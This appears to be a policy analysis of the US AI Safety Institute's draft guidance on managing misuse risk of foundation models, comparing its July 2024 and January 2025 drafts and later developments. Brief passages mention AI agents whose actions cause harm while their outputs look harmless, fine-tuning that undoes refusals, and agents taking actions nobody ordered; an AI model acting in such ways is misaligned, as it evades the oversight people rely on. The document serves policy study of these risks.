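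The Stanford researchers also wanted developers to release test code and data where possible, because even a full description may not be enough. The Frontier Model Forum worried that such releases could help attackers bypass safeguards. Published questions might also end up in the training data of later models, which could then do well because they had seen the answers. The Forum suggested publishing some of the prompts and data and keeping the rest secret. The Stanford researchers also accepted partial release, so the disagreement was mostly about how much to disclose. The Chamber asked AISI to clarify that it didn't expect companies to make their documentation public, whereas MIRI wanted documents to be public unless a risk assessment showed disclosure would be dangerous.

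The Stanford researchers asked AISI to encourage evaluations designed by outsiders, because reproducing a company's test can reveal mistakes in it but still leaves the company to decide what to test. They welcomed the legal protection for good-faith research in the draft and wanted developers to also let researchers appeal accusations of breaking the company's terms of service. OpenAI had supported having outside specialists grade its biology experiment, which gives outsiders less independence than letting them choose the questions.

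Some commenters also looked ahead to AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little human instruction. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) warned that misuse could spread through networks of agents. Schuett and colleagues said ordinary monitoring might miss such misuse because an agent's written output may look harmless while its actions cause damage, and because several agents may together do something that isn't apparent from watching any one of them. They suggested monitoring the effects of agents' actions and giving agents a way to identify themselves to the people and online services they deal with.

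## The January 2025 revision and what followed

On January 15, 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute released a second draft of the guidance. It kept the seven objectives and the focus on initial developers, but added roles for the rest of the value chain and gave developers more freedom in applying the practices. Both changes resemble what OpenAI reportedly asked for, although the first draft already contained parts of them.

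### Roles for the rest of the chain

In the first draft, AISI encouraged downstream companies to share information and build protections into their own systems, but it listed no practices specifically for them. The second draft adds a section that covers eight groups.

| Group | What AISI suggested | Objectives to consult |
|---|---|---|
| Compute providers | Protect model weights, and agree with developers on how much protection the risk calls for | 3 |
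| Model hosting platforms | Set terms of service that discourage misuse, and monitor for violations | 6, 7 |
| Companies that adapt, build on or deploy a model | Start from the developer's information, then manage the risks of their own product | All if necessary, mainly 5 and 6 |
| App stores and other distribution platforms | Set terms of service, add safeguards to models they offer directly, and share reports of misuse | 6, 7 |
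| Outside evaluators and auditors | Review developers' documentation and help set standards for audits | 1, 4, 5, 6 |
| Academics and other researchers | Develop safeguards and better ways to measure risk | 1, 4, 5 |
| Government agencies | Study sensitive risks in classified settings, enforce the law and strengthen society's defences | None named |
| Users and the public | Report misuse and flaws in models | None named |

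AISI kept all the objectives it had set for initial developers. It explained that these developers know the most about a model's design and basic capabilities, can reduce risks early, and control how the model first reaches other people. It added that in many cases "they may share responsibility with downstream actors".

The new roles are less demanding than the developer's. AISI wrote that the other groups "should" manage misuse risk, but it described most of the specific steps as things they "can" do. It gave them no separate list of documents to produce, so a deployer decides how much of the developer's list to adopt. The roles also overlap, so a developer, a hosting platform, a deployer and an app store might all monitor the same product. AISI advised them to share what they find but did not say which of them should act on it.

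### More room for the developer's judgment

In the second draft, AISI presented its practices as examples of how organisations can meet the objectives in a way they "deem appropriate and proportionate" to the risks of their models. It added that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources. In a new footnote, AISI acknowledged that the science may not yet allow developers to fully achieve some objectives, in which case the practices may only help them make progress. The footnote comes close to meeting SIIA's request to label some practices aspirational.

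Practice 2.1 changed the most. Under the first draft, a developer set a threshold of unacceptable risk for each threat profile. Under the second, it matches each worrying capability with measures to control it, then documents how it chose the measures and why they are adequate. For example, a developer that feared a novice would use its model to work on a dangerous pathogen would previously have written down how much of that risk was unacceptable. It might now write that a model able to troubleshoot such work needs a filter on certain requests and checks on who is making them.

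This fits the GovAI researchers' advice to rely more on capabilities, which developers can test. But the researchers wanted developers to set capability thresholds, and AISI did not ask for those either.

The January 2025 revision still refers to a limit on risk in two places. Developers should consider risks in light of their "organizational risk tolerances", and when they release a model, they should document why its risks fall within those tolerances. But none of the practices now includes defining the tolerance. An outsider reading the documents might learn why a company thought its safeguards were good enough, but not how much risk it was willing to accept.

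The new title of Objective 3, on protecting a model from unauthorised access, includes the words "if necessary". This is a smaller change than it appears, because AISI had already set that condition in July. The new title makes the condition more prominent, which is useful to developers who intend to publish their weights. For models that depend on secrecy, AISI kept its advice to adjust or halt development if the risk of theft becomes too high.

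Several smaller edits also loosened the guidance. The first draft told developers to consider modifying, delaying or cancelling a model's release if they could not manage its risk. The second mentions only modifying or delaying it. In the appendix of safeguards, AISI replaced the option of not developing a model with the option of delaying its development, although the heading beside it still refers to stopping. The first draft also told developers to rely on external, independent red teams, whereas the second lists independence as one of several factors to consider when choosing a team.

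The most worrying edit changed who should see the developer's records. In July, AISI wanted the recipients to be independent of the developer and able to hold it to account, for example by publicising its failings. In January, it suggested sharing the records with other developers, deployers and others in the supply chain, "as appropriate", to advance the science of safety. A customer or rival may learn a lot from the records but has less reason to expose the company that supplied them. AISI also gave developers more freedom to judge what is proportionate, which is harder to defend when there is less independent checking of how they use it.

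The revision also made other parts of the guidance more specific. It now advises developers to test a model during training, after training and once it is part of a downstream product. It also advises them to estimate both the likelihood and the harm of each kind of misuse, and to compare earlier predictions with the real-world effects of similar models. AISI also specified what others would need to reproduce a test.

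### Marginal risk and how to measure it

In July, AISI asked developers to compare a model with the other tools available to a malicious user. In January, it made this comparison part of the guidance's scope, and the guidance now applies to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". A developer that finds its model adds no misuse risk beyond that of existing tools could therefore decide that most of the guidance doesn't apply.

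The baseline still includes existing AI models. AISI told developers to update their estimates when changes elsewhere make society more or less vulnerable, but it didn't suggest adding up the small increases from a series of models.

The revision adds three appendices that give developers more help with measuring misuse risk. The first is a general guide that covers types of tests, from multiple-choice questions to laboratory work, and how closely each resembles the misuse it is meant to represent. The other two apply the guidance to chemical and biological weapons and to cyberattacks.

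Developers can use easy tests to show that a model is harmless. If a model fails at something much easier than making a weapon, it probably can't help much with the weapon. But AISI noted in the chemical and biological appendix that these tests often have limited value, because the best models already match human experts on them. Developers then need evidence that is harder and more expensive to get.

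Uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without a model's help, usually provide the most informative evidence. AISI advised making these studies large enough to rule out a worrying effect, and looking closely at the most successful participants as well as the average. If most novices gain nothing from a model but two complete the whole task, the average may look reassuring even though the result is worrying. When tests conflict, AISI recommended erring on the side of caution.

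Under the second draft's standard, OpenAI's inconclusive experiment with GPT-4 would count as evidence of safety only if it was large enough to rule out a dangerous effect.

The same appendix gives government a larger role. Companies understand their models, but intelligence and law enforcement agencies know more about who might attempt an attack and how. AISI suggested that these agencies supply threat profiles for companies to test against, which would share responsibility without requiring more of a developer's customers.

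### A chemistry assistant under both drafts

The drafts differ most clearly in practice when one firm adapts another's model. Suppose a large developer sells access to a general-purpose model, and a small software company fine-tunes it on chemistry papers, connects it to a literature search and sells the resulting assistant to laboratories. The assistant helps chemists work out why a reaction failed, but it might give the same help to someone trying to make a toxic agent.

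Under the first draft, nearly all the work falls to the developer. The developer lists the poisoner among its threat profiles, sets a limit on that risk, tests the model on safe tasks that need similar skills, and has a red team attack its safeguards. Before allowing fine-tuning, it considers whether customers could use it to undo the model's refusals. It then tells the software company what steps to take and asks it to monitor for misuse. AISI encourages the software company to cooperate and add suitable protections but gives it no practices to follow, such as checking whether fine-tuning on chemistry papers has made the model both more capable and less likely to refuse.

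Under the second draft, the developer keeps most of these tasks, including forecasting, testing and attacking the model. But the developer now judges the poisoner's risk against what existing tools offer, and chooses safeguards to suit the capability instead of first setting a limit. To help with that choice, the appendix classes laboratory assistance as "High-Impact Dual-Use", meaning that it has important legitimate uses but could also do serious harm. For such capabilities, AISI suggested checking that users belong to a real institution and monitoring them more closely than ordinary customers. It suggested much tighter restrictions on help with spreading a chemical agent, which has few legitimate uses.

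The software company now has its own role. It starts from the developer's information and, if necessary, reviews all seven objectives, paying most attention to those on safeguards before release and monitoring afterwards. It might test whether the fine-tuned assistant still refuses dangerous requests, limit sales to verified laboratories, and watch for suspicious patterns of questions and report them to the developer. It is well placed to do this because it knows what data it added, which tools it connected and who its customers are.

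This is a better division of work, but it has two weaknesses. The software company depends on the developer for information about the original model, and voluntary guidance does not entitle it to any. The software company also decides for itself whether a full review is necessary. An assistant that can help make a poison is just as dangerous when a small company sells it, even though a small company might reasonably do less than a large one.

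AISI offered a cheaper method that could help companies with limited resources. They can compare their model with a widely used one whose risks are better understood, and skip the most expensive tests if their own performs much worse on relevant questions. This would work for a company that had made only superficial changes to a model. It is less useful for the chemistry assistant, because the company trained it to outperform the original model at chemistry.

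### Why AISI made the changes

NIST said the revisions were meant to make the guidance easier to use and to incorporate feedback on the first draft. It listed marginal risk, open models and the supply chain among the main updates but didn't attribute any change to a particular commenter.

Two of the changes match OpenAI's reported requests, but this is weak evidence of influence because so many others asked for the same things. The AI Alliance wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes in line with its earlier feedback, including more detail on when to carry out each practice. Both may be right, since their requests overlapped with each other and with those of several trade associations.

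AISI also had its own reasons for making changes. It had asked about collaboration across the supply chain before the comments arrived, so it already suspected that the first draft said too little about this. In October 2024, while AISI was revising the draft, the president directed it in a national security memorandum to issue guidance on testing these models and managing their risks. The second draft cites that memorandum, which may account for some of the new material.

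The evidence of influence is somewhat stronger for narrow requests. The Stanford researchers asked AISI to list the details that others need to reproduce a test, and AISI then listed much the same details, though someone else may have privately suggested the same thing. No similarly specific evidence connects OpenAI to the revision. AISI was in regular contact with the company under their testing agreement, which makes influence possible but doesn't show that it happened.

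Groups that wanted strong guidance were fairly pleased with the second draft. The Center for Democracy & Technology called it "a marked improvement" on the first, though it was concerned about insiders assessing risks. The Center for AI Policy praised the expanded advice for the supply chain. Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) arrived on March 14, the day before the deadline. These groups evidently didn't think that sharing responsibility more widely excused developers. That is consistent with the text, which adds duties for downstream companies to those of the developer.

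### The guidance after January 2025

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, five days after the second draft appeared, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. This weakened the legal basis for the guidance, though the draft also rested on an earlier law, the National AI Initiative Act, and NIST continued to take comments until March. The rescission ended the order's reporting requirement, which had been the draft's closest connection to a legal duty.

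No final version is known. Werner (2024), in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, still called the document a draft in a note added in March 2026, and described it as an active initiative as of August 2025. The second draft is therefore the latest known text, and developers who cite it are citing a proposal.

AISI has changed its name twice. In June 2025, NIST (2025) presented plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

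CAISI still writes voluntary guidance, but some of it addresses a different danger. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which it wrote with the NSA and CISA in October 2026, concerns AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. Its definition of such actions excludes those that an attacker tricks an agent into taking, so it leaves out much of what AISI meant by misuse.

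NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence, is closer to the old draft. This new draft is devoted to uplift studies, which had been one part of the chemical and biological appendix. CAISSI requested comments on it in November 2026, with a deadline of February 22, 2027.

### From voluntary guidance to mandatory requirements

OpenAI's view of whether the government should compel developers to act also appears to have changed. In March 2024 it praised AISI's voluntary approach, but in 2026 it reportedly called for mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI could still hold the same view of flexibility, because a mandatory rule can leave developers free to choose their methods. For example, a law might require every developer of a powerful model to test whether the model helps people make chemical weapons, but let each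 developer design its own test.

Requiring tests by law but letting developers choose them has advantages. Under voluntary guidance, a company that tests carefully bears costs that a careless competitor avoids, and a legal requirement would make both pay. Developers could also still drop outdated tests, which is the main benefit of flexibility. OpenAI would benefit commercially from both features, since it already runs many such tests and would prefer its rivals to face the same expense, but that doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

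But a mandatory rule needs some specific requirements that voluntary guidance can omit. If Congress made the second draft compulsory as written, a developer could comply by doing whatever it deemed appropriate and proportionate, and a regulator would struggle to prove a violation. Congress would have to specify which risks developers must assess, who may check the results, and what happens when a model fails. It would also have to set a limit on acceptable risk or name someone other than the developer to set it.

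A law that imposed penalties would also have to define shared responsibility by specifying which company must monitor the chemistry assistant and what the developer must tell that company about the underlying model.
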